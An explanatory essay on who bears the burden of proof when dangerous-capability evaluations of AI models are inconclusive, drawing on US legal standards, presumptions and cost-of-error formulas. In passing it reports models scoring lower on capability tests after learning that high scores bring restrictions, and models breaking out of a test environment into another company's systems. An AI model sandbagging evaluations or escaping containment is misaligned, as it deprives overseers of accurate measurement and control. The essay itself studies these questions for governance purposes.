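# Burden of proof and rebuttable presumptions when an AI model's capability is uncertain

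## When an evaluation cannot settle whether a model is dangerous

In AI governance, the burden of proof over dangerous capabilities determines who must convince whom, and who bears the risk of error, when tests leave it unclear whether an AI model could help cause severe harm. One such capability is helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, and both lawmakers and developers attach extra duties to the results, but the tests are often inconclusive. Lawmakers can handle this doubt in several ways, each of which places the risk of error on different people. They can presume danger from an easily measured fact, such as the amount of computation used to train the model, and let the developer rebut the presumption. They can also require the developer to prove safety from the start, or require a regulator to prove danger before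 any duty applies.

### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs one for dangerous capabilities. Staff write tasks that represent the abilities a malicious user would need, then try to get the highest score they can from the model. They also define the level of capability at which misuse could occur and translate it into a score on those tasks. If the model stays below that score, they can argue that it needs no special safeguards.

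One biological example is a virology troubleshooting test, in which the model has to work out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. People usually learn this skill through laboratory work, so the test is a fair sign of whether a model could make up for a user's lack of experience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written by more than 100 experts, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on such a test. Evaluators rarely test the dangerous activity itself, because doing so could breach weapons treaties or national security law. They test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results whether the model could help with the dangerous activity.

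In cyber security, evaluators can run tests that are closer to a real attack. They give the model a program with a known flaw and check whether it can write a working attack. The benchmark CyberSecEval 2 includes buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory a program has set aside.

The trigger is the level of capability at which extra legal duties begin. Company policies also set triggers, through "if-then" commitments. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company would add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its own framework, OpenAI commits to halting development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a set standard.

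In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability with two other possible bases for a safety threshold: training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) and risk (the likelihood and severity of harm). Compute is easy to measure early but is a poor proxy for danger, so they would use it as a first filter. Risk is what people ultimately care about, and other industries set limits on it. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base a decision on, so Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds.

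So far, laws tie duties to test results less than company policies do. The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models' providers face stricter requirements, and California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. Most other risk management was still voluntary in early 2026.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model that completes a task under fair conditions has shown that it can do the task, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have posed the wrong problem or a broken one. The testers may also have written poor prompts, supplied too few tools or allowed too little computing time. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation produces the same test failures as a lack of ability. Safety training may also lead a model to refuse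 a task that it could perform. Experimenters have also seen models score lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might succeed with further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with it. Evaluators have no principled method for telling when they have reached the model's best performance.

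In the original CyberSecEval 2 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a workflow. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have understated its capability on these tests by a factor of twenty. GPT-4 Turbo is an old system, but Bengio and colleagues cite more recent models from which outside parties reportedly drew greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

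Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the worry is human misuse, evaluators only have to find what an attacker could get from a model, not everything it could ever do. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure to find a dangerous capability is evidence that attackers would fail too. They can gain an advantage by working with a copy that has had no safety training, or by training a copy on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief obtains them. In any case, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are good enough to outdo every attacker.

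A failed attempt to elicit harmful output can still be evidence that a model is safe. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test result depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring, the assumed threat and the sampling. The strength of the evidence from a failure depends on how likely the procedure was to succeed against a dangerous model and against a safe one. Suppose a campaign of simulated attacks would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the campaign were equally likely to succeed against both kinds of model, its failure would leave those odds unchanged.

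Successes can also mislead, because a model may have seen the test questions during training or found a shortcut to the right answers in a multiple-choice format. Successes are harder to interpret when the trigger is a rate, since one genuine success shows that a model can do the task but not how often it does. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that has to distinguish a model that produces harm on 1% of prompts from one that does so on 0.5%. The worse model should produce about five harmful outputs and the better one between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected from either model, so it is evidence for the lower rate. The lower-bound argument is therefore strongest when the question is whether a model can do something at all.

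### Three outcomes and two errors

An evaluation can show that a model has a capability at the trigger level, or rule that out. Often it does neither, and the result is unresolved. A report that allows only "pass" and "fail" hides this, because a model passes both when the test rules the capability out and when the test is too weak to detect it.

Auditors of content moderation face the same problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) distinguishes a finding, no finding and an uninformative check, and notes that a smaller sample makes findings rarer without making the system better. It recommends that auditors set the boundary between "no finding" and "uninformative" before they extract the data. This matters at least as much for AI models, because a developer who decides only after testing how much was enough can call almost any limited test clean. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026),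 on testing AI agents in commercial products, allows a verdict of "indeterminate" and requires the record to name the person authorised to accept the remaining uncertainty.

In 2025, several developers released major models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. It chose to apply the stricter safeguards under its own policy, but a legal rule also has to cover developers who would choose otherwise.

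Whoever acts on an unresolved result may treat a model as below the trigger when it is above it (a false clearance), or as above the trigger when it is below it (a false alarm). Better testing can reduce both errors, but reading the same evidence more strictly reduces false clearances and increases false alarms.

Wrongly clearing a dangerous model mostly hurts outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems an attacker uses the model to shut down. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure because many of the potential harms fall on third parties and legal liability for them remains unclear, so a developer may have too little reason to prevent them. Wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous hurts the developer first, through delay, the expense of safeguards and the loss of customers to less cautious rivals.

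False alarms also harm the public. The ability to find software flaws helps people repair them, and over-broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In biology, some of the abilities that worry governments are also useful in medical research.

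Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. These companies therefore decide how thoroughly to test, and they directly bear the losses from a false alarm but only part of the harm from wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Even a company acting in good faith can stop too early, because further testing takes time and money and a clean result is a convenient place to stop.

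### Doubt about capability and doubt about harm

A model can have a dangerous capability and still do little damage. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately, because none of them determines the others. A model with hazardous knowledge may refuse to share it, so a knowledge score alone can overstate the risk. A refusal rate alone can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions when it does answer.

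Even with a capable model, a person also faces physical obstacles to causing injury. The CSIS guide describes the skills, money, materials and equipment a person needs before a given harm becomes feasible. AI provides some of these for some people but leaves others missing. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Because this is a null result and newer models have since overtaken those tested, the trial supports only a modest conclusion about what novices could do today.

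The two kinds of doubt call for different evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues distinguish two versions. An inability case is an argument, based on capability tests, that the model could not do the harm. A red-teamed case starts from the assumption that the model has the capability, and its evidence is that simulated attackers failed to get past the safeguards. However, users sometimes obtain harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. Safeguards are also specific to a deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to other users.

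Good safeguards may be a reason for lighter duties on a developer, but they do not show that a model falls below a capability threshold set by lawmakers.

### Model M

In a hypothetical case where only the capability of a model, M, is in doubt, the law's trigger for extra duties is a long-run success rate of at least 1% on a dangerous task. Evaluators give M 100 independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, and M fails them all. Real triggers are rarely this exact, and most company frameworks set no explicit numerical limit on risk, but a number makes it possible to see how much doubt the test leaves.

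The result does not show that M has the capability, since nobody has seen it perform the task, but it does not rule the capability out either. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would fail 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The upper confidence bound, which is the highest success rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level, is also above the trigger at the usual 95% level. Both calculations assume that the evaluators brought out M's full ability. If a skilled user could get more from the model than they did, the test rules out even less.

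M's developer can fairly object that there is no sign of danger, and a regulator can fairly reply that a model at the trigger would often have produced the same record. They agree on the evidence but still need to know whether the developer may release M as if it were below the trigger, whether the extra duties apply in the meantime, and who must pay for the next round of trials.

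## Burdens, standards of proof and presumptions

Courts regularly have to decide cases in which the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. They use separate rules for who must bring evidence, who loses if doubt remains, how sure the decision-maker must be, and what the decision-maker must assume until someone shows otherwise. The dispute over model M involves all four, and a lawmaker who changes one can change the outcome without new evidence about the model.

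### Production and persuasion

"Burden of proof" can mean either of two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party who bears it loses if doubt remains. American lawyers long used the one phrase for both. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the difference to decide a dispute over benefits for injured workers in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

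The Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule to these claims, under which the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro died of nerve cancer soon after injuring his back and neck at work, and his widow claimed that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. In both cases the department found the evidence evenly balanced and awarded benefits under the rule.

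The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how US federal agencies make decisions. In the hearings it covers, the party who asks for an order has the "burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. The department argued that this meant only the burden of production, which would have let it rule for claimants when the evidence was evenly balanced. Six of the nine justices disagreed, finding that by 1946 lawyers generally understood the phrase to mean the burden of persuasion. Under that reading, a claimant must lose if the evidence on each side is equally strong. The justices therefore rejected the true doubt rule, and neither award was upheld.

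The three dissenting justices relied on reports from the committees that had prepared the law, which described a burden of "coming forward" with evidence. Both sides could bear that burden, whereas only one side can bear the burden of persuasion on a given point. Even on the majority's reading, Congress can still pass a statute that lets the other side win when the evidence is evenly balanced. The majority objected to each agency deciding this for itself.

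An unresolved evaluation of an AI model creates the same problem as Ondecko's evidence. On the same evidence, the regulator loses if it must show that the model has reached the trigger, and the developer loses if it must show that the model is below it. Ondecko's case was unresolved because the evidence on each side had equal weight, while an evaluation may be unresolved because there is hardly any evidence. The burden of persuasion settles both kinds of doubt in the same way.

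The burden of production can move between the parties during a case, but the burden of persuasion normally stays with the same party. Under the California Evidence Code's *Section 550* (2009), the burden of production on a fact lies with whichever party would lose on that fact if nobody offered more evidence. The burden of production begins with the party who has the burden of persuasion.

Suppose a regulator must prove that model M has reached the trigger, and its only evidence is the 100 failed trials. The regulator has probably not met even the burden of production, so the developer need not reply. If the regulator adds an expert who testifies that the evaluators used poor tools and that a skilled user would succeed far more often, the developer must answer this evidence or risk losing. The regulator still bears the burden of persuasion.

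The same principle limits what a regulator can do when the developer bears the burden of persuasion. The committee reports on the 1946 law warned that an agency may not "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence" from a licence applicant. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court took this to mean that once an applicant has made a credible initial case, the agency must rebut or accept it.

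### How convinced the decision-maker must be

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence that the decision-maker needs before finding a fact proved. It applies only to the burden of persuasion. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards:

- More likely than not, which US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, is the usual standard in disputes over money. The two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.
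- Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard. Courts use it for some allegations of fraud, and before the government takes away a person's citizenship.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal convictions. It places almost the whole risk of a mistake on the state.

In this case, Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington in a mental hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The court held that because confinement takes away a person's liberty, the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence.

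The court declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Whether someone committed a crime is usually a question of specific, knowable facts, but whether a patient is dangerous depends on how experts interpret the facts. Because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain, the court doubted that a state could ever meet that standard. The same difficulty would arise with AI evaluations, where experts can agree on the test scores but disagree about what a skilled user could achieve with the model. If a law demanded near-certainty, whichever party had the burden would lose most of the difficult cases.

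The court also admitted that nobody had directly studied how well jurors understood the differences between the three standards. It guessed that people could tell the highest from the lowest more easily than they could place the middle one. A technical regulator could avoid some of this vagueness by stating its standard as a probability, if it had a sound way to estimate probabilities.

When a US civil statute doesn't specify a standard of proof, courts usually apply the more-likely-than-not standard. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over unpaid overtime at a food distributor. The employer had the burden of showing that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay, and the trial judge ruled against it for lack of clear and convincing evidence. The justices unanimously held that the more-likely-than-not standard applied and sent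 the case back for the lower court to consider whether the employer had met it.

Under that decision, a higher standard applies if a statute or the Constitution requires one, and in a few uncommon cases, mostly where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. The employees argued for a higher standard because their employer controlled much of the evidence. The court replied that employers also control most of the evidence in discrimination cases, which use the ordinary standard. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their models, but a US court would probably not raise the standard for that reason alone. A legislature that wants developers to meet a higher standard should write it into the law.

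### How closely a court checks an agency

Standards of proof are easy to confuse with standards of review, which govern how closely a court checks an agency's decision. An agency deciding whether a fact is more likely than not to be true weighs all the evidence itself. A reviewing court usually decides only whether the agency had an adequate basis for its finding.

In the United States, the common test for findings of fact is "substantial evidence". The test is not demanding. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) that it means more than a trace of evidence, and enough that a reasonable person might accept it as adequate. Michael Biestek had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that people with his disabilities could do, but she declined to hand over the private surveys behind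 her figures. The court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, although such a refusal could count against an expert who was otherwise unconvincing.

The court took a similarly deferential approach in an asylum case, *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, in March 2026. According to *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*, by the law firm Quarles, judges must apply the substantial-evidence test even when the only dispute is whether agreed facts amount to persecution. They may overturn the agency only if any reasonable decision-maker would have had to reach the opposite conclusion.

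Courts in the European Union use a comparable test, manifest error of assessment, for complex technical judgements by EU authorities. They check that the evidence is accurate and complete enough to support the conclusion, but they do not replace the authority's technical judgement with their own.

These tests give the first decision great weight. Suppose two credible experts disagree about whether the evaluators brought out M's full ability. A regulator could reasonably believe either one, and a US court would probably uphold the finding. But if the regulator called the evidence evenly balanced and then ruled for the wrong party, a court could correct the ruling, as happened with the true doubt rule. Who bears the burden is a question of law, on which judges need not defer to the regulator in the same way.

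### How a presumption works

A presumption lets proof of one fact substitute for proof of another that is harder to prove. The California Evidence Code's *Section 600-607* (2009) defines it as an assumption that the law requires the decision-maker to draw from an established fact. An inference is optional, and the decision-maker may draw it if it seems reasonable.

In Ondecko's case, for example, US regulations presumed that a miner with black lung disease had got it from his work if he had spent at least ten years in the mines. The claimant had to establish the basic fact, which was that the miner had the disease and had worked in the mines for ten years. The presumed fact was that the work had caused the disease. The mining company could dispute the basic fact, for instance by showing that he had worked for only eight years, or rebut the presumed fact with evidence of another cause. The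 presumption did not help Ondecko prove that he had the disease.

The EU AI Act uses the same structure when it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities based on the amount of computation used to train it. The effect of any such presumption depends on what happens once the other party produces contrary evidence.

Some presumptions disappear once the opposing party produces contrary evidence that a reasonable person could accept, even if the decision-maker does not believe it. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory, and the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 302 Commentary* describes it as the most widely adopted position in the United States. The decision-maker then weighs all the evidence as if there had never been a presumption, but the basic fact remains evidence of whatever it naturally suggests. If a developer rebutted a presumption based on training compute, a regulator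 could still treat heavy use of compute as some sign of capability.

Other presumptions shift the burden of persuasion, so the party opposing the presumption must disprove the presumed fact. North Dakota, for example, presumed that a death was accidental rather than suicide. When a man with accident insurance died of a gunshot wound, his insurer had to prove that he had killed himself. Lawmakers can strengthen a presumption further by raising the standard of proof needed to rebut it. The California Evidence Code's *Section 660-670* (2009) presumes that the legal owner of a property is also entitled to its full benefits, and only clear and convincing proof can rebut this.

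Under the California Evidence Code, presumptions that affect only the burden of production exist to help decide the case at hand. For example, the law presumes that money one person hands to another was owed, which saves the recipient from proving an ordinary debt. Presumptions that shift the burden of persuasion serve a wider policy under the Code, such as protecting the validity of marriages. A lawmaker who presumed capability from compute only to avoid testing every model could choose the first kind, but one who wanted to protect outsiders from models that were wrongly cleared would have reason to choose the second.

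Congress argued over this choice when it adopted *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers federal civil cases. The drafting committee wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion, because it thought the bursting bubble gave them too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House found this too strong and proposed that a presumption should count as evidence even after the other side had offered contrary evidence. The Senate's committee objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and added that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. Congress followed the Senate, so under Rule 301 a presumption shifts only the burden of production unless a federal statute provides otherwise. Some states take a middle position. Indiana's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2014) gives a presumption "continuing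 effect" after contrary evidence arrives but does not shift the burden of persuasion.

The drafters' worry applies with some force to AI. A developer has nearly always run some tests, so it can easily produce contrary evidence. If a modest set of tests that the model failed is enough for a reasonable person to conclude that it is below the trigger, a disappearing presumption ends almost as soon as the case begins.

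Under a conclusive presumption, the presumed fact cannot be rebutted. *Key Points*, a summary of the US law of presumptions, classes it as a substantive rule of law rather than a rule about evidence. A statute that conclusively presumed every model above a compute threshold to be dangerous would in effect regulate all of those models. A developer could still dispute how much compute it had used, but its capability tests would be irrelevant.

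### The rules applied to model M

To apply a standard of proof to M, the decision-maker has to turn the test result into a probability, which requires an estimate of M's capability from before the test. Suppose the decision-maker thought M equally likely to have a 1% chance of success on each attempt or no chance at all. A model with a 1% chance fails all 100 trials about 37% of the time, while a model with no chance always does. After 100 failures, the probability that M is below the trigger is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%.

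If the developer must show that M is below the trigger, which has a 73% probability, it wins under the more-likely-than-not standard. On the same evidence, it loses under the clear-and-convincing standard if, purely for illustration, that standard means 80%. If the regulator must instead show that M has reached the trigger, which has only a 27% probability, it loses under both standards.

For M, who bears the burden decides the case under the 80% standard but has no effect under the more-likely-than-not standard. Under the 80% standard, neither party can prove its case when the probability that M is safe lies between 20% and 80%, so the party that bears the burden loses. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

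The result also depends on the decision-maker's starting view. A decision-maker who began 90% sure that M was at the trigger would still be about 77% sure after the same 100 failures, and the developer would lose under either standard. A standard of proof concerns how sure the decision-maker is about this model, unlike the 95% confidence level that statisticians often use, which describes how reliable a method is over many uses.

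Now suppose the regulator would normally have to prove that M is dangerous, but the law presumes this from M's training compute. The parties agree on the compute figure, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not". The table below shows whether the extra duties apply.

| Evidence about M's capability | Presumption disappears when met with evidence | Presumption shifts the burden of persuasion | Conclusive rule |
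|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credible experts disagree, leaving the evidence evenly balanced | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 failures, with a 73% probability that M is below the trigger | No | No | Yes |
| 10 successes in 100 trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With no evidence about capability, either rebuttable presumption decides the case. When credible experts disagree and the evidence is evenly balanced, the regulator loses under a disappearing presumption, because the developer's expert is enough to remove it, but the developer loses under a burden-shifting presumption. In the other two rows, the evidence is strong enough that the result is the same as with no presumption.

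If the developer had to show an 80% probability that M is below the trigger to rebut a burden-shifting presumption, the 100 failures would no longer be enough. On the same starting assumptions, 500 failures and no successes would raise that probability above 99%. The developer would then win under either standard, unless the rule was conclusive.

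## How the costs of error set the standard of proof

Legal textbooks seldom explain why the usual civil standard is "more likely than not" (above 50%) rather than 30% or 70%. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) argues that the standard should depend on how much each kind of mistake harms society. A lawmaker can turn this idea into a simple formula for deciding whether to restrict an AI model.

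### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the probability that a model has reached the trigger, A the cost of a false alarm and C the cost of a false clearance. A regulator that treats the model as dangerous makes a mistake only if the model is safe. The expected cost of that choice, meaning the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability, is (1 − p) × A. If the regulator clears the model instead, the expected cost is p × C. Treating the model as dangerous is therefore the cheaper choice when

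p × C > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + C).

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials. In his version, as described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a jury compares the harm of acquitting a guilty person with the harm of convicting an innocent one. The table shows the thresholds for three ratios of these harms.

| Cost of a false clearance compared with a false alarm | Treat the model as dangerous if the probability of danger is above | Probability of safety needed to clear it |
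|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 99% |

The last two columns describe the same rule. The same models would face extra duties whether a law required the developer to show a 95.2% probability of safety or the regulator to show a 4.8% probability of danger. Assigning the burden of proof therefore doesn't determine which models face those duties unless the law also states the standard.

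The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs of error. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify a high standard of proof by saying that the stakes are high. But high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

The costs also depend on what the extra duties are. C is the harm that the duties would have prevented, and A is the loss they would cause if the model were safe. Kaplow compares the choice to medicine, where a doctor may recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin to someone with a small chance of benefiting but wants near-certainty before starting a dangerous cancer treatment. Similarly, a law could require a developer to report test results when the probability of danger is 1%, and forbid release only when it is much higher.

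The numbers of false alarms and false clearances depend on the models under review and the quality of the evidence, as well as on the threshold. A cost ratio of 1 to 20 therefore does not mean that the regulator will make 20 false alarms for each false clearance. If it reviewed 100 models, each with a 50% probability of being dangerous, it would restrict all of them and could expect about 50 false alarms and no false clearances.

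### Penalties and licences

The formula does not suit every legal decision. When a court fines a company for something it has already done, the fine cannot undo the harm. It is useful mainly because it deters others. The main drawback is that people who fear a mistaken penalty may avoid useful activity. Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof then depends on how many harmful and useful acts a small change in the standard would prevent, which has almost nothing to do with the probability that this particular company broke the law.

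Licences are different because refusing one prevents the future conduct directly. Kaplow's examples include drug approvals, mergers and permits for nuclear plants. The probability of harm matters in these decisions, as do the sizes of the harm and the benefit. An examiner should want stronger evidence of safe driving from someone who will transport hazardous substances than from an ordinary motorist. A drug that helps fewer than half of patients may still deserve approval if it greatly helps those it does help and its side effects are mild. The more-likely-than-not standard gives the best result in such cases only if wrongly granting a licence and wrongly refusing one are equally harmful.

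Deciding whether a developer may release a model is more like granting a licence than imposing a fine. But developers will anticipate the decision, so a strict rule could lead them to abandon both dangerous and useful projects before anyone tests a model. Kaplow recommends weighing these effects alongside the direct costs and benefits of refusing permission.

They also make it hard to judge a rule by its record. Kaplow imagines a city where police ticket parked cars at random and courts uphold half the tickets by flipping a coin. Paying the meter makes no difference, so nobody pays. Every driver the courts penalise is therefore guilty, even though the system is useless. A regulator could likewise have a bad rule even if all its alarms turned out to be correct.

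### Waiting and irreversible harm

The basic formula covers only two choices, but a regulator can often hold a model back while someone runs more tests. Suppose permanently restricting a safe model causes a loss of 10 units, holding it for a month causes a loss of 0.5, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 20. If the regulator had to make a permanent decision today, it should restrict the model when the probability of danger was above 10 / (10 + 20), or about 33%. If a month of testing would settle the question, the regulator should hold the model at any probability above 0.5 / (0.5 + 20), or about 2.4%.

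At a 10% probability of danger, for example, clearing the model today has an expected cost of 2 units, restricting it permanently has an expected cost of 9, and waiting costs at most 0.5. More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision, so it tends to be most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold. But real tests rarely settle the matter in a month. If each round of testing ends with a request for another, a temporary hold can become as costly as a permanent restriction.

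Waiting is attractive in this example partly because one mistake is easier to undo than the other. A regulator can later release a model it has held back, but a developer cannot retrieve every copy of a model's weights after publishing them. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access once it discovers a danger. Suppose this reduces the cost of a false clearance from 20 times the cost of a false alarm to five times. The threshold then rises from 4.8% to about 17%, with no change in the model's capability.

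### Who should produce the evidence

The formula treats the evidence as fixed, but the rules affect how much evidence people collect. Judges often place the burden of production on the party with easier access to the facts. In US tax disputes, for example, taxpayers usually must produce evidence about their own finances. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows that the cheapest arrangement depends on probability as well as access.

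In their model, both parties know what the evidence would show. The party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other party has no reason to present anything. Applied to AI, this means that a regulator with the burden would pay to present evidence only when the model was dangerous, and a developer with the burden would pay only when it was safe. The burden should therefore fall on the regulator if

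probability of danger × regulator's cost < probability of safety × developer's cost.

If 10% of models were dangerous, putting the burden on the developer would be cheaper only if the regulator's evidence cost more than nine times as much as the developer's. The difference could easily be that large if the regulator cannot use the model or see the developer's records. A right to inspect the records would reduce the difference, but Hay and Spier point out that searching an opponent's files is expensive when only the opponent knows which ones are useful.

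Hay and Spier's model supports a narrower conclusion than "the developer has the evidence, so the developer should bear the burden." It assumes that the evidence already exists and that the right side always wins, so the only remaining goal is to minimise the cost of presenting evidence. With AI models, evidence about a dangerous capability often does not exist until someone pays for a test, and nobody knows the result in advance. A lawmaker therefore has to consider which party would test more thoroughly as well as which could test more cheaply.

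An AI developer's silence is also harder to interpret than a defendant's. If a defendant has a reliable video of an accident and declines to show it, a court can infer that the video is unfavourable. If a developer discloses no test result, a regulator can draw the same inference only if it knows that the developer ran the test.

The standard of proof affects effort too. According to Kaplow, prosecutors whose careers depend on the share of cases they win may respond to a higher standard by bringing fewer cases and working harder on each. Defendants may work less because they can win more easily. A developer has a similar reason to stop testing when more results cannot change the decision. If a law required a 99% probability of safety and the best available tests could support only 95%, further testing would not help the developer get clearance. A very lax standard would also give it little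 reason to test. A developer that chooses its own methods may also prefer a weak test to a strong one.

### Value judgements in the evidence

Lawmakers make a value judgement when they decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Some philosophers argue that scientists also make value judgements when they interpret evidence. These philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim "inductive risk".

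The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, showing that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should take more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Heather Douglas later developed this argument. According to *Inductive Risk*, she holds that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error when they set standards of evidence.

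Critics usually object that scientists can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Rudner replies that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, and so deciding that the evidence for it is sufficient. Other critics, such as the philosopher Isaac Levi, say that value judgements are needed only for decisions about how to act, not for decisions about what to believe. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), the philosopher Katie Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

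Evaluators of AI models have to make choices that affect the probability they report. They decide what counts as a success, whether to discard a trial in which a tool broke, and how likely danger was before the test. Even the confidence level is partly a convention. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%.

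A reported probability is still useful despite these choices, but they may lead to the same concern being counted twice. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 4.8% because lawmakers consider a false clearance 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If evaluators estimate a 3% probability of danger but report 6% to be cautious, the model becomes subject to extra duties even though the threshold already accounts for the seriousness of the harm. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting their best estimate, a range around it and the choices that most affect it.

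### Objections and replies

Nobody knows the true values of A and C, and Kaplow admits that officials would struggle to measure the quantities his analysis requires. But every standard of proof implies some view of the costs. A 50% threshold in a licensing decision implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. An old saying holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2018) interprets this as a judge's estimate of relative costs. In Kaplan's formula, a ratio of ten to one means a jury should convict only if it is at least 91% sure.

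A regulator can also work backwards from the evidence. If it puts the probability that M is dangerous at 27%, it only has to decide whether a false clearance would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above 2.7.

Numbers can give a false impression of accuracy. Tribe argues in *Trial by Mathematics* that lawyers have greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials, and that these methods conflict with other important values. Günther (2026), by contrast, argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise the expected costs of injustice. Tribe's concern about conflicting values has less force for a regulator deciding whether to license a product than for a court deciding whether to punish a person. But the risk of false precision is at least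 as great for AI regulators, because they have much less experience to draw on.

When the possible harm is a catastrophe, C should be the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a dangerous model would cause one that the extra duties would have prevented. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, and that chance is 1 in 50,000. C is then 20 times A, and the threshold is again 4.8%. If a regulator instead used the full harm of the catastrophe as C, the threshold would be about one in a million, and no realistic test could clear any model.

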